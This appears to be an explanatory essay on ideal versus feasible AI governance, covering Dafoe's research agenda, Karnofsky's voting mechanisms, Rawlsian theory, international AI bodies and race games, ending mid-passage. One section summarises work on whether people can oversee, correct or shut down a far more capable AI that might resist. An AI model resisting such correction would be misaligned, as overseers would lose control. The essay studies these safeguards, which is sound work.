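# Ideal and Feasible Governance of AI

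## The difference between ideal and feasible governance

AI governance is the set of norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. An institution here is a lasting arrangement of rules and roles that determines who may decide what, such as a treaty body, a regulator or a company charter. Ideal governance is the study of what institutions the parties would build if they could cooperate sufficiently, while feasible governance is the study of what they can reach and maintain, starting from today's governments, companies and rivalries.

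Suppose two rival states both want a limit on the largest AI training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Each fears that the other will rush and neglect safety, and neither wants to stop alone.

A designer who starts from the ideal asks what the two states would set up if distrust were not an obstacle. This includes how large a training run may be and who may change that limit as the technology changes. It also includes whether a joint body votes, whether each state holds a veto, and whether countries outside the agreement get a say or a share of the earnings from permitted systems. A designer who starts from the feasible has the same goal but asks whether either legislature would ratify the deal and whether inspectors could count chips without learning military secrets. This designer also asks how many months would pass before one state noticed the other cheating, and how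 far ahead the cheat would be by then.

Ideal work on this problem might propose a joint agency with its own inspectors, while feasible work might propose a promise to notify the other side before a very large training run. Both can be good proposals, but they answer different questions. Critics confuse those questions when they reject the agency because nobody would agree to it tomorrow, or the promise because it falls short of what the danger calls for.

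### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe (2018) established and named the field of AI ideal governance in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe divided AI governance research into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI systems can do, what they may soon do, and how hard it is to make them safe. AI politics covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers compete and cooperate over the technology. AI ideal governance covers the arrangements these parties would want if they could agree on them.

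Dafoe compared the whole effort to building a new city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel. Someone has to understand what developers, residents and businesses each want, how they might harm one another, and how to get them to cooperate. And someone has to draw a master plan attractive enough for people with different interests to agree on it. For the two states and their limit on training runs, the equivalent of knowing about steel is knowing whether outsiders can observe a run, or tell a safe system from an unsafe one, without intruding too far. Dafoe expected most research to touch more than one cluster. His own agenda does, since it puts both his models for an international AI agency and his conjectures about when states cooperate under politics.

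The defining question of ideal governance, as he put it, is "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" It covers which kinds of AI people develop and deploy, who does so, for what purposes and under what limits. An answer needs an account of the values people share, or would share if they understood themselves and the world better. It also needs an account of what the powerful parties want and which mechanisms would assure them that a proposed regime is compatible with their interests.

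Dafoe called this cluster the least developed, both in his document and among the people then working on AI governance. The document has about nineteen pages on the technical landscape, fourteen on politics and four on ideal governance, and open questions take up a good part of those four. Political scientists and economists have long studied constitutions and voting rules, so he urged the new field to learn from them and recruit them.

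Dafoe wanted designs for ideal governance to take politics into account. He asked for them to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each party, especially the powerful ones, has reason to follow them given its own interests. He also asked for political stability, which he expected designers to achieve through ordinary constitutional detail: who may take which decisions, under what conditions and voting rules, and who receives what information. At one point he described the aim as "a feasible model of ideal long-run AI governance".

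An ideal designer may leave out mostly the path from the present to the institution. An institution is accessible if people can get to it from where they are, and stable if it would last once they got there. Dafoe requires an ideal design to be stable but postpones the question of whether it is accessible. He wrote that if researchers can produce a model that is appealing, realistic and self-enforcing, the remaining problem is sequencing, or how to move from the present to that future. A designer who starts from the feasible instead begins with the moves open to the two states this year and follows each to see where it leads. Both designers eventually have to deal with incentives, inspection and cheating, but they differ over which question to take up first, and so over what they hold fixed while they work on it.

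Dafoe's claim that the problem "reduces" to sequencing is probably too optimistic. For the two states, sequencing means deciding who halts first and what each may do while the inspectors are setting up. A stable end state does little to help if every route to it leaves one side vulnerable for a time.

Dafoe later added the path as a fourth cluster, policy, in the slides for his talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. Policy translates long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. One project in the slides is the windfall clause, which he developed with Cullen O'Keefe and other colleagues. The long-term goal is for everyone to share in the wealth from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The near-term action is for companies to promise now that they will distribute profits above some enormous threshold (say, a trillion dollars a year)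 to all of humanity. Agreement is easy to reach because a company gives up almost nothing by signing while such profits are remote, and everyone else gains a guarantee. It is harder to tell whether the agreement would be stable, since a company might not honour it once it made such profits.

### Starting from scratch

Others have used the same phrase differently. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked what governance system you should set up if you are starting from scratch and can do it however you want. His question doesn't involve rival states, and it applies to companies, nonprofits and informal associations as well as countries. The system is a constitution, a charter or a set of bylaws that sets out who has authority, how they get it, what rules they must follow and how those rules can be changed. Karnofsky wanted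 options far from current practice, such as sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot), rather than another comparison of presidents with parliaments. He knew of little literature on the subject apart from the theory of voting.

Karnofsky's most immediate case was an AI company that might make a normal commercial product or might change the world. Standard corporate rules would give control to shareholders, most of them investors. A nonprofit board would exclude shareholders, which makes it hard to raise money, and Karnofsky thought such boards were often accountable to nobody in particular. If one or two founders keep a controlling stake, the company is in effect a dictatorship. A vote for everyone in the world, with checks and balances, is a rather poor fit for a small firm whose work few people understand. He had spoken with the heads of more than three organisations struggling with such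 options, and he often saw founders put together something close to the usual model and hope to fix it later. This worried him because any later change has to go through the rules the founders first chose, and more people acquire a stake in those rules every year.

Karnofsky's question is wider than Dafoe's because it need not involve AI, but much narrower because it concerns a single new organisation. Dafoe was thinking about the whole world, where the parties already exist, hold power and have to consent. Karnofsky's question lets a founder design an organisation from scratch, while Dafoe's imagines cooperation among parties who do not yet cooperate. A new company's charter can take effect soon after its founders agree on it, so they largely avoid the long process that the two states face. Karnofsky worried about what happens afterwards, when habits and informal influence pull an organisation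 away from its written rules.

The sub-field that has grown out of Dafoe's agenda falls somewhere between them. It focuses on AI but can consider institutions of any size. A conventional study of a private research laboratory's role in safe AI development would probably begin with current regulation and the laboratory's incentives. An ideal-governance study could instead begin with what a laboratory committed to safety would write into its constitution and which values it would follow. Such work need not be utopian. Sortition, for example, is a proposal about what future institutions should look like, but much of its appeal is that it makes up for the weaknesses of actual voters, who are often busy and poorly informed.

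### Rawls and the three debates he started

Political philosophers were debating this choice of method well before 2018, using terms from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls worked out principles for a just society by assuming that everyone complies with what justice demands, and that natural and historical conditions are favourable, so that the society is developed enough to be just. This is ideal theory. Non-ideal theory drops one or both of these assumptions. Rawls gave non-ideal theory only a few pages, because he believed that nobody could systematically understand how to respond to injustice without having the ideal first.

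Valentini argued in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) that the dispute over Rawls's method was three separate disputes, and that the participants were often talking at cross purposes. AI ideal governance has a different position in each.

One dispute is about compliance, the extent to which the parties do what the rules require. A full-compliance theory sets out what people owe when everyone else does their part. A partial-compliance theory has to set out what they owe when others do not, and Valentini doubted that any single rule could do this. She imagined Sandra, a rich woman in an unjust society, whose fair share of giving would help end poverty if everyone else gave theirs, but they give nothing. Sandra could give far more at little cost to herself, and many would think she should. Hugh, in the same society, campaigns for reform five hours a week. Extra hours from him would change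 little because the cause needs more campaigners, so his fair share may be all he owes. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but nobody would join him and he would achieve nothing except hostility towards himself, so perhaps he owes less than his share. A state whose rival has just broken the agreed limit on training runs must similarly choose whether to tighten, keep or drop its own limit. The examples suggest that the right choice depends on what each response would achieve.

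Despite its name, AI ideal governance does not assume full compliance. If the two states could count on full compliance, their treaty would need no penalties and no verification (checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party keeps its word). Dafoe's demand for self-enforcing arrangements makes sense only if somebody may be tempted to break them. He assumes enough cooperation to set up an institution, but not that everyone will comply once it is running.

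A separate dispute, between utopian and realistic theory, concerns which facts a theorist should respect. G. A. Cohen, at the utopian end, held that principles of justice don't depend on any facts. In his view, facts matter only later, when people weigh justice against other values and settle the rules they will live by. Rawls took moderate scarcity and limited altruism into account. Jeremy Waldron wanted theorists to also account for the fact that reasonable people disagree about justice itself. Political realists, including Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss, wanted theorists to consider existing power and human selfishness, and many would put peace and order ahead of justice.

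Ideal and feasible principles both have drawbacks. Valentini supposes that justice requires the wealthy to give 60% of their income to the poor. Hardly anyone will, so the principle has little practical effect. A theorist who takes selfishness as given might prescribe 1%, which people might actually give, but this would hide how far they fall short of justice. The two states could make either mistake. A limit based purely on the danger may go unsigned, but if they base it on what both governments will sign this year, people may come to treat it as the measure of what is safe.

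Following Joseph Carens, Valentini holds that the right amount of idealisation depends on what the theory is for. A theory meant to measure how badly a society is failing should take few facts as given, and certainly not the unjust conduct it is supposed to measure, while one meant to prescribe what will work given common human flaws should include many more. She concluded that Rawls's followers and the realists were mostly answering different questions. AI ideal governance sits towards the realistic end of this scale. Dafoe assumes that powerful parties have conflicting interests and that institutions can fall to a tyrant or a majority, but he sets aside the present shortage of cooperation, which is a very large omission when the parties are two rival states.

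The distinction between ideal and feasible governance is closest to the one between end-state and transitional theory. An end-state theory describes a long-term goal, and a transitional theory describes how to approach it, usually in gradual steps. Dafoe's ideal governance is end-state work, while sequencing and the policy cluster in his slides are transitional. The division is not perfectly clean, because Dafoe wanted to build some mechanisms of the distant design into institutions straight away, while the stakes are still fairly low. His example was commitments to redistribute future wealth, which people may agree to more readily before anyone knows who will own it. Whether a reformer needs the end state at all to choose the next step is a separate dispute.

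### Whether to keep the labels

The word "ideal" is not very informative if the same research programme falls on the non-ideal side in one dispute, towards the realistic end of a scale in another and on the ideal side in the last. McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”*, draw the radical conclusion that political theorists should give up the terms "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory", except in a few unusual contexts.

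McPherson and Plunkett base part of their case on a survey of how philosophers use the terms "ideal theory" and "non-ideal theory". Valentini's three readings do not cover all the uses. Zofia Stemplowska counts a normative theory as non-ideal if it recommends things that are both desirable and achievable for us from our current situation, and as ideal otherwise. Elizabeth Anderson distinguishes theories by whether they treat ideals as outside standards for practice or as hypotheses that people test in practice. Scholars also disagree about whether Cohen's views fall within the debate. McPherson and Plunkett point out that philosophers coined these technical terms for a purpose. Such terms are useful if they mark an important division or make discussion more precise, and McPherson and Plunkett find that these two do neither.

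McPherson and Plunkett also think the terms do some harm. A theorist looking for general principles of fair cooperation may have a good reason to assume full compliance. Another theorist, with a different project and a different assumption, may borrow that reason without noticing that it no longer applies, because both projects are called ideal theory. McPherson and Plunkett do not object to idealisation as such, and they think critics make the same kind of mistake when they find a real fault in one idealisation and then dismiss ideal theory as a whole.

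McPherson and Plunkett doubt that agreeing on a better definition is worth philosophers' effort. They see no single bundle of idealisations that would be useful across most political questions. A new definition also helps only if a great many people adopt it, whereas a single writer can stop using a word and benefit at once. Anyone who wants Rawls's original meaning can specify it. McPherson and Plunkett recommend that theorists replace the labels with a plain description of which features of the world they idealise, how far, and why.

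A designer who followed this advice in the case of the two states would stop talking about "the ideal treaty". She might write that she assumes both governments ratify and neither hides a data centre for the first five years, that she assumes nothing about third countries, and that her aim is to find out what limit the danger would justify. This takes longer to write, but it lets a critic accept the assumption about ratification and reject the one about hidden data centres, which is more useful than arguing over whether the treaty is too idealistic.

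The case against the broad philosophical labels is persuasive. It is weaker against "ideal governance" as Dafoe uses the term, because his question openly states its main idealisation, that the parties can cooperate sufficiently. But he does not say how much cooperation is sufficient, and by McPherson and Plunkett's standard he should. Two states that trust each other enough to admit foreign inspectors could build a very different institution from two states that would hand their largest computers to a common agency.

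## How an ideal set of AI institutions is designed

Dafoe divided the design work into three steps. A designer first states the values that the institutions should serve, starting from what people want and what they may owe one another, and turns these values into a list of criteria. The designer then looks for mechanisms, meaning rules and bodies, that would meet the criteria, and draws up a blueprint. Finally, the designer writes a vision, a short account of what life under the blueprint would offer, so that people with different interests can understand it and want it.

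The order is only a rough guide. A designer working on the two rival states' limit on training runs may find that no inspection scheme satisfies both governments' wish for secrecy. She then has to return to an earlier step and reconsider how much that secrecy matters.

### Stating the values

Publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, governments and companies want different things from AI. Dafoe wanted designers to find out what each group wants, how to mediate between the groups, and how long-term trends such as secularisation and nationalism may change their values. People can also be mistaken about their own values, so he looked for principles that would "learn with us" and keep us from large mistakes.

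One response to disagreement is to commit to a moral standard and work out what follows. *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, starts from human flourishing, which it takes to require political stability and economic empowerment. It then uses a framework of "power-sharing liberalism" to derive a series of tasks for government. This approach gives definite answers, but a government that rejects liberalism has little reason to accept them, which is a problem if that government is one of the two rivals.

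In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to avoid choosing a standard by asking how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's political priorities, whatever those priorities were. They called this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should move in response. The arrows need not lead to the same position. For example, a libertarian and a socialist might both move towards more redistribution and still end up far apart.

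Suppose someone thinks states should give economic equality an emphasis of X today. Under the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, that person should give it an emphasis of f<sub>Y</sub>(X). The function might add a fixed amount, so that people who rate the importance of equality at 2 and 7 out of 10 today would move to 4 and 9. It might also change what people mean by equality, because some kinds of inequality could stop mattering while others grew. The method depends on f having some pattern. If every ideology needed its own answer, theorists would have to go back to arguing over one standard at a time.

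The clearest pattern comes from great wealth. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would give everyone $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, this would require output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. A guaranteed income today would pay far less, take a larger share of output and possibly discourage work. Anyone who cares even slightly about poverty therefore has a stronger reason to support the policy in that economy than in today's. For an extremely rich state, the difference between giving away nothing and giving away 0.1% of its income would matter a great deal, and far more than the difference between 1% and 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting criterion "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

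Bostrom and colleagues derived twelve such criteria, or desiderata, and grouped them under four headings.

| Heading | Desideratum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence very probably arrives, and people enjoy the benefits soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers have affordable ways to make systems behave as intended, and they proceed with caution |
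| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | If a failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe, somebody takes drastic measures in time |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems adapt without chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone who bears the risk gets a share of the gains |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Society satisfies values that few people oppose once doing so takes only a tiny share of resources |
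| Allocation | Continuity | Order persists, and wealth and power do not become needlessly concentrated or change hands at random |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | People coordinate the creation of new minds, so that numbers do not outrun resources or swamp elections |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers can judge a situation that old assumptions no longer fit |
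| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Decision-makers can act fast worldwide, or slow the technology to the pace of their decisions |
| Process | Adaptability | People can revise laws and norms to suit new conditions |

Some of these follow from ordinary fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, so she should also share the benefits if it goes well. Others come from features of digital minds that no existing constitution covers. If digital persons had one vote each and could copy themselves, they could win an election by making enough copies. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let voting power go to whoever could afford the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues mention a form of unequal voting in which a voter who creates a new person splits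 her vote with that person, so that no family line gains voting power by growing.

Consent could also become a weaker safeguard if someone built a system that could persuade almost anybody of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had access to a qualified AI adviser. The same worry would apply to a government that signed a treaty on the advice of a rival's AI system.

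An arrow gives designers a direction, but they also need to know how far to go and what to do when two arrows conflict. For example, conditional stabilisation may require someone to have the power to impose worldwide surveillance, but continuity is supposed to prevent such concentrated power. The method is also less neutral on the pace of development than on generosity. People who hope superintelligence will cure ageing in their lifetime have a reason to hurry, while people who care mainly about the distant future can wait. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the weight an actor gives to speed depends on its values. They also say that their list may be incomplete, and they leave concrete proposals to others because the best proposal depends on who has to carry it out.

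Dafoe reduced the list to two principles that he thought crucial in the present world, security and autonomy, and he saw that they conflict. Security covers AI safety and stabilisation, while autonomy covers freedom, continuity and sovereignty. Inspectors who could enter any building at any hour would give the two states the most security but take away the most sovereignty. Dafoe asked which stabilising arrangements would infringe least on autonomy. His question suggests choosing the least intrusive design that provides enough security, though someone still has to decide how much is enough.

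### Four bodies for states

Dafoe described four international bodies that might prevent or end a race to build AI, each more powerful than the last. He also warned that institutions can fail at two extremes, totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. These dangers clearly depend on what a body can do, though he did not work through them for each one.

The weakest institution is a safety agency that writes and administers standards. Without agreed standards, the two states could follow different rules while each sincerely believed it was keeping the agreement. Dafoe thought such an agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. It needs expertise and recognition but no means of coercion, so anyone who captured it would probably do so quietly. For example, companies employ many of the relevant experts and could steer the agency towards a standard that their own systems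 already meet.

An inspectorate would also check compliance and rule on breaches, and could then authorise states to impose sanctions. Dafoe modelled it on the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It needs access to data centres and records. It also needs members who will act on its rulings, because it cannot punish anyone itself. A bloc with a majority on its governing board could condemn a rival and excuse its allies, and a government could place spies among the inspectors.

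An enforcement body would have the means to compel compliance. Dafoe did not specify those means, but for training runs they might include control over the supply of new chips or a way to disable chips remotely. The body would have to be strong enough to stop a great power against its will. Whoever directed it could therefore coerce every member, including those that had broken no rule.

The strongest body would control the dangerous technology itself. Dafoe called this the "Atomic Development Authority" model, after the American plans for atomic energy that led to the failed Baruch Plan of 1946. The authority would have a monopoly on the most advanced AI and would be sufficiently independent of the great powers. Inspection would be easier in one respect, since any advanced project outside the authority would be a breach. But a faction that seized the authority would hold the most powerful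 technology in the world, with no rival developer to oppose it.

Countries protect themselves against capture with free elections, rights of political expression, independent courts, divided powers, constitutional rights and federalism. Some would suit an international body well. For example, a treaty could have one body set the limit on training runs, another carry out inspections and a court settle disputes. Elections are harder to transfer because the members are states of very different sizes. If each state had one vote, many small states could outvote the two that own most of the computers, but if votes were proportional to computing power, everyone else would have almost no say.

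Each increase in a body's power may add security, but it takes away autonomy and makes capture more dangerous. Unless the risk of cheating is extreme, the two states should probably prefer an inspectorate to a development authority. The case for the authority is much stronger if a hidden project could produce superintelligence before the other side could respond.

### Mechanisms for companies and new states

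Founders who start from scratch have more freedom, and Karnofsky listed mechanisms they could use. He illustrated sortition with a replacement for the American presidential election. Officials would pick 1,000 Americans at random, perhaps pay them to study the candidates full-time for several months, and then let them vote. Random selection makes the group representative, and its small size gives each member a reason to take the decision seriously.

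Quadratic voting lets people cast more votes on the questions they care about most. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one question uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. Because each extra vote on a question uses more credits than the last, voters have a reason to reveal how strongly they feel instead of putting everything on one issue. The rule is vulnerable to people who pose as several voters. Someone who split 100 credits between two false identities could cast about seven votes on a question with each, or 14 in total, where an honest voter could cast ten. Digital persons who can copy themselves would make this problem much worse.

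Some of Karnofsky's other mechanisms make it harder for incumbents and old rules to stay in place. Under soft term limits, a representative would need a larger supermajority for each further term. A "jubilee" clause would make an organisation choose a new constitution every so many years from the ten drafts with the most signatures, unless a supermajority blocked the process. He also listed proxy voting, in which people hand their votes to someone better informed, and futarchy, in which prediction markets directly control decisions. He expected trouble with any rule that rewards expertise or a good track record, because people can politicise how these are measured.

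Majority rule can leave a large minority with no power. If 51% of a legislature agrees on how to spend $1 trillion, the other 49% controls none of it. Under proportional decision-making, a group with 20% of the votes would control 20% of the money. A decision such as whether to ban an activity is harder to divide, and for these cases Karnofsky pointed to proportional chances voting. Newberry and Ord proposed this method in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) for a person torn between moral theories. They imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how strongly the person believes it.

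Suppose that 70 members of a 100-member parliament support a bill and 30 oppose it. Under majority rule, the bill passes. Under proportional chances voting, the members hold a lottery that gives the bill a 70% chance of passing. They could roll a ten-sided die and pass the bill on a seven or below, or draw one ballot at random and let it decide.

Members negotiate before they vote, and the lottery gives both sides a reason to do so. Suppose ten opponents offer to support the bill in return for an amendment, which would raise its chance of passing from 70% to 80%. If each supporter values the original bill at 10 points and no bill at 0, a 70% chance of the original is worth 7 points to her. An 80% chance of the amended bill is worth more than that as long as she values the amended bill at more than 8.75. The majority should therefore be willing to give up as much as an eighth of the bill's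 value to win ten votes.

A compromise that all 100 members support would be certain to pass. The 70 should accept it if they value it at more than 7. The 30, who value no bill at 10 and the original bill at 0, should accept it if they value it at more than 3. If the members bargain well, they may rarely need the lottery.

Karnofsky saw that a group could improve its odds by repeating a vote. If the 70 can call the same vote again whenever they lose the draw, they have a 91% chance of winning within two attempts, and more with further attempts. A fixed timetable, or a separate body that decides when votes take place, would help. Lotteries are also a poor way to make irreversible decisions. If 5% of an AI company's board wanted to release a system that the other 95% considered catastrophic, the company would have a one in twenty chance of releasing it.

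A professional investor who had served on the boards of three private companies and four nonprofits told Karnofsky that a board's chair has far more influence than the other members, although each has one vote. The investor also said that companies have generally not tried unusual structures because these are not legally possible. This legal objection is serious for an AI company, which has to take a form that existing law offers. It is weaker for a new state, whose founders write the law. Legislators can also add new forms. In 2013, Delaware began to allow public benefit corporations, which pursue a public purpose as well as profit.

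Karnofsky's list is also heavily weighted towards voting. The founders of an AI company have to decide who sees the results of safety tests, because even a clever voting rule does little good if the voters never see them. They also have to decide who can halt a training run and how to remove a chief executive who ignores bad news.

### Describing the result

Dafoe did not expect the work on values and mechanisms to produce anything simple soon, but he still wanted a simple, appealing account of what cooperation would bring. He believed that safe development would bring vast benefits and unsafe development vast harm, so it would be foolish to squabble over relative gains if this made safe development less likely. In a footnote he tried out the name "Paretotopia", which recalls "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

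The guaranteed income calculation is a good start on such a vision. People in both rival states can understand an offer to give everyone a comfortable income for a twentieth of world output. But the calculation leaves out who would collect the money and who could stop the payments, so it can't replace the blueprint.

A designer should decide early whether she wants the vision to motivate people or to guide their actions. A motivating vision can omit details such as voting rules, but a guide to action has to connect to policies and strategies for reaching the goal. In either case, she should check that the vision is consistent, has room for different identities and ways of life, and achieves the virtue it is built around, such as justice or liberty. She should also ask whether people would enjoy living there. Older utopias are useful evidence because historians can study what attracted people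 to them, what still appeals today, and why attempts to build them failed.

### Testing a finished design

A design can meet its designer's criteria and still be a bad way to govern. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) proposed six tests for any design that gives an artificial agent a governing role. Most come from theories about human institutions, so designers can also apply them to ordinary agencies.

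- Legitimacy: whether the body has a right to govern, which superior knowledge alone does not give it.
- Accountability: whether outsiders can see what it does, make it justify its decisions and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: whether people can correct it or shut it down in practice as well as on paper.
- Non-domination: whether the governed can effectively contest its decisions. Even a kind ruler dominates people who have no way to resist.
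- Subsidiarity: whether it handles only what lower levels of government cannot.
- Institutional resilience: whether the rest of the system can carry on if it fails.

Rost treats each of these as a necessary condition, so a proposal that fails one is inadequate. He admits that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. In the European Union, for instance, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law takes over a matter that belongs at a lower level. If the objections carry at least a third of the votes, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a draft regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the draft but said it did so because the draft lacked political support among member governments. Designers of an inspectorate for the two states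 could therefore let a court, not the inspectorate itself, decide whether the inspectorate has exceeded its mandate.

Rost mainly considers an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited matter such as checking compliance with a treaty. Humans can override or dissolve it, and they must periodically renew its authority. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He still concludes that better design alone cannot solve the problems of legitimacy and non-domination.

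The difficulty with legitimacy comes from Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires rulers to justify their power in terms citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people can't follow an AI system's reasoning because they lack the tools to inspect it, from incomprehensibility, where they couldn't follow it even if they could inspect all of it. Better tools may solve opacity but not incomprehensibility. Non-domination, which Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in other people's lives. The usual reforms, changing the oversight rules or replacing officials, would not end domination here because it comes from the gap in ability between AI systems and people. Rost thinks the problems of legitimacy and non-domination both need new political theory.

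He is more hopeful about the other four tests. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's mandate. Without them, the mandate would tend to grow as legislatures gave the system more work because it performed better, and as crises were used to justify exceptions. Using several AI systems that check one another would avoid dependence on a single one. Accountability and corrigibility depend largely on technical progress in reading a system's reasoning and in building systems that accept correction even when they could resist it.

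Rost also found that safeguards can fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one later. These checks work separately because legislators and their advisers know enough to judge the bank's performance. If an AI system were far more intelligent than its overseers, they could not properly assess its reasoning, its answers to their questions or the case for replacing it. Rost calls the missing condition "cognitive comparability", which means that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability.

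Critics may suspect that this result is built in, since Rost takes his tests from democratic theory and applies them to an agent he defines as superhuman. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is only a partial answer, because he defines a "radical" gap in ability as one where overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition. His sorting of the failures by what might fix them is more useful, but even this depends on whether advanced AI reasoning turns out to be incomprehensible or merely opaque, since opacity alone would make legitimacy a technical problem.

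The development authority would face this problem most directly of Dafoe's four bodies, because it would own the most capable systems and its staff would be tempted to let them govern. Rost suggests restricting an AI authority to matters where people can judge the outcomes. In the treaty between the two states, an AI system might estimate how many chips a data centre holds, and human inspectors could check the estimate by counting. The two governments would still decide how large a training run may be.

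## How a shared ideal can help rivals cooperate

Dafoe argued that an ideal can show people where to go and also make it easier for rivals to cooperate now, if they can agree on an appealing picture of the future. He hoped that a good enough model of AI governance could be a "beacon" that guides them out of a situation in which each races because the other does. Simple game theory suggests that he was right about some races and wrong about others, depending on what a rival would gain by racing while the other side held back.

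### Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas

Each of the two states can either hold back, by keeping to the limit on training runs, or race. The points below show how much each government values each outcome. The two games differ in only one number.

| What the states do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races and the other holds back | 7 for the racer, 0 for the other | 13 for the racer, 0 for the other |
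| Both race | 4 each | 4 each |

In the assurance game, each state's best outcome is for both to hold back, and its worst is to hold back alone. Neither wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, but both may race because each fears being left behind.

Suppose one state thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. It can expect 10p points if it holds back too, and 7p + 4(1 − p) points if it races. Holding back is better when

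10p > 7p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 4/7.

The state therefore needs to be about 57% confident that the other side will show restraint. It also has to consider what the other side thinks of it. A peaceful government that suspects its rival is only 50% confident in it should expect the rival to race, and so should race too. Two governments that both prefer restraint can therefore end up racing and getting 4 points each instead of 10.

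A shared design can raise p without making either government more peaceful. Suppose each state thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is willing to hold back, but only a 60% chance that they both mean the same thing by it. They may disagree about whether the limit covers a training run split between three data centres, or further training of an old model. Each state's confidence that the other will stay within the limit is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is too low. If a published design specifies what the limit covers and raises the chance of a common understanding to 95%, confidence rises to 76% and both can hold back. Dafoe expected states to agree more easily on what counts as compliance if the agreement was simple, appealing and stable.

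An appealing vision can also reduce how confident each state needs to be that the other will show restraint. If it convinces both governments that mutual restraint is worth 16 points instead of 10, each needs to be only 31% confident. But both have to accept the same design. If one government's ideal gives every country an equal vote and the other's allots votes by computing power, each may use its own ideal as a reason to reject the other's.

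In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 13 points instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival races. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would gain 3 points by cheating. Neither a clear definition of compliance nor a picture of a better future that both would enjoy removes that gain. Both states therefore race and get 4 points each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if they both held back.

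To escape the prisoner's dilemma, the states have to change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a state that races while the other holds back, and other countries penalise it if it is caught. Any penalty above 6 points makes cheating worse than keeping the agreement. A penalty of 12 lowers the cheat's average payoff from 13 to 7, which produces the assurance game in the table. A shared design is then useful again, because the states still need confidence in each other.

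The threat to stop cooperating can replace the penalty if the states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each state would race forever after one betrayal. With these numbers, both should hold back as long as each round has at least a one in three chance of leading to another. The threat would not work if cheating successfully just once could produce superintelligence and end the contest.

### Which game describes a race to build AI

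Dafoe defined a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage, which makes it sound like a prisoner's dilemma. He also suggested that states are more likely to cooperate over AI when they both see a strong interest in agreement, already trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can check it quickly and publicly, lose little if the other side cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. He thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about mutual interest, if the parties came to see both the danger of racing and the benefits of cooperating. He was also more hopeful about trust, because China and the West had a fairly cooperative relationship compared with rivals in other arms races. He wrote this in 2018, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

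Which game a government faces depends heavily on how dangerous it would be to win. Suppose that winning alone with a safe system is worth 20 points and a disaster is worth 0. A government that thinks a rushed system has a 65% chance of being safe values racing alone at 13 points, so it is in the prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks the chance is 35%, it values racing alone at 7 points and is in the assurance game, provided its other payoffs stay the same. Two governments with identical values could therefore face different games because they disagree about how likely a rushed system is to be safe, which is a technical question.

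*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each firm chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. That level is also the firm's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that avoids disaster gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a firm would hate to see a rival win. If enmity is 0.8, a losing firm gets only 0.2 when a rival wins and avoids disaster.

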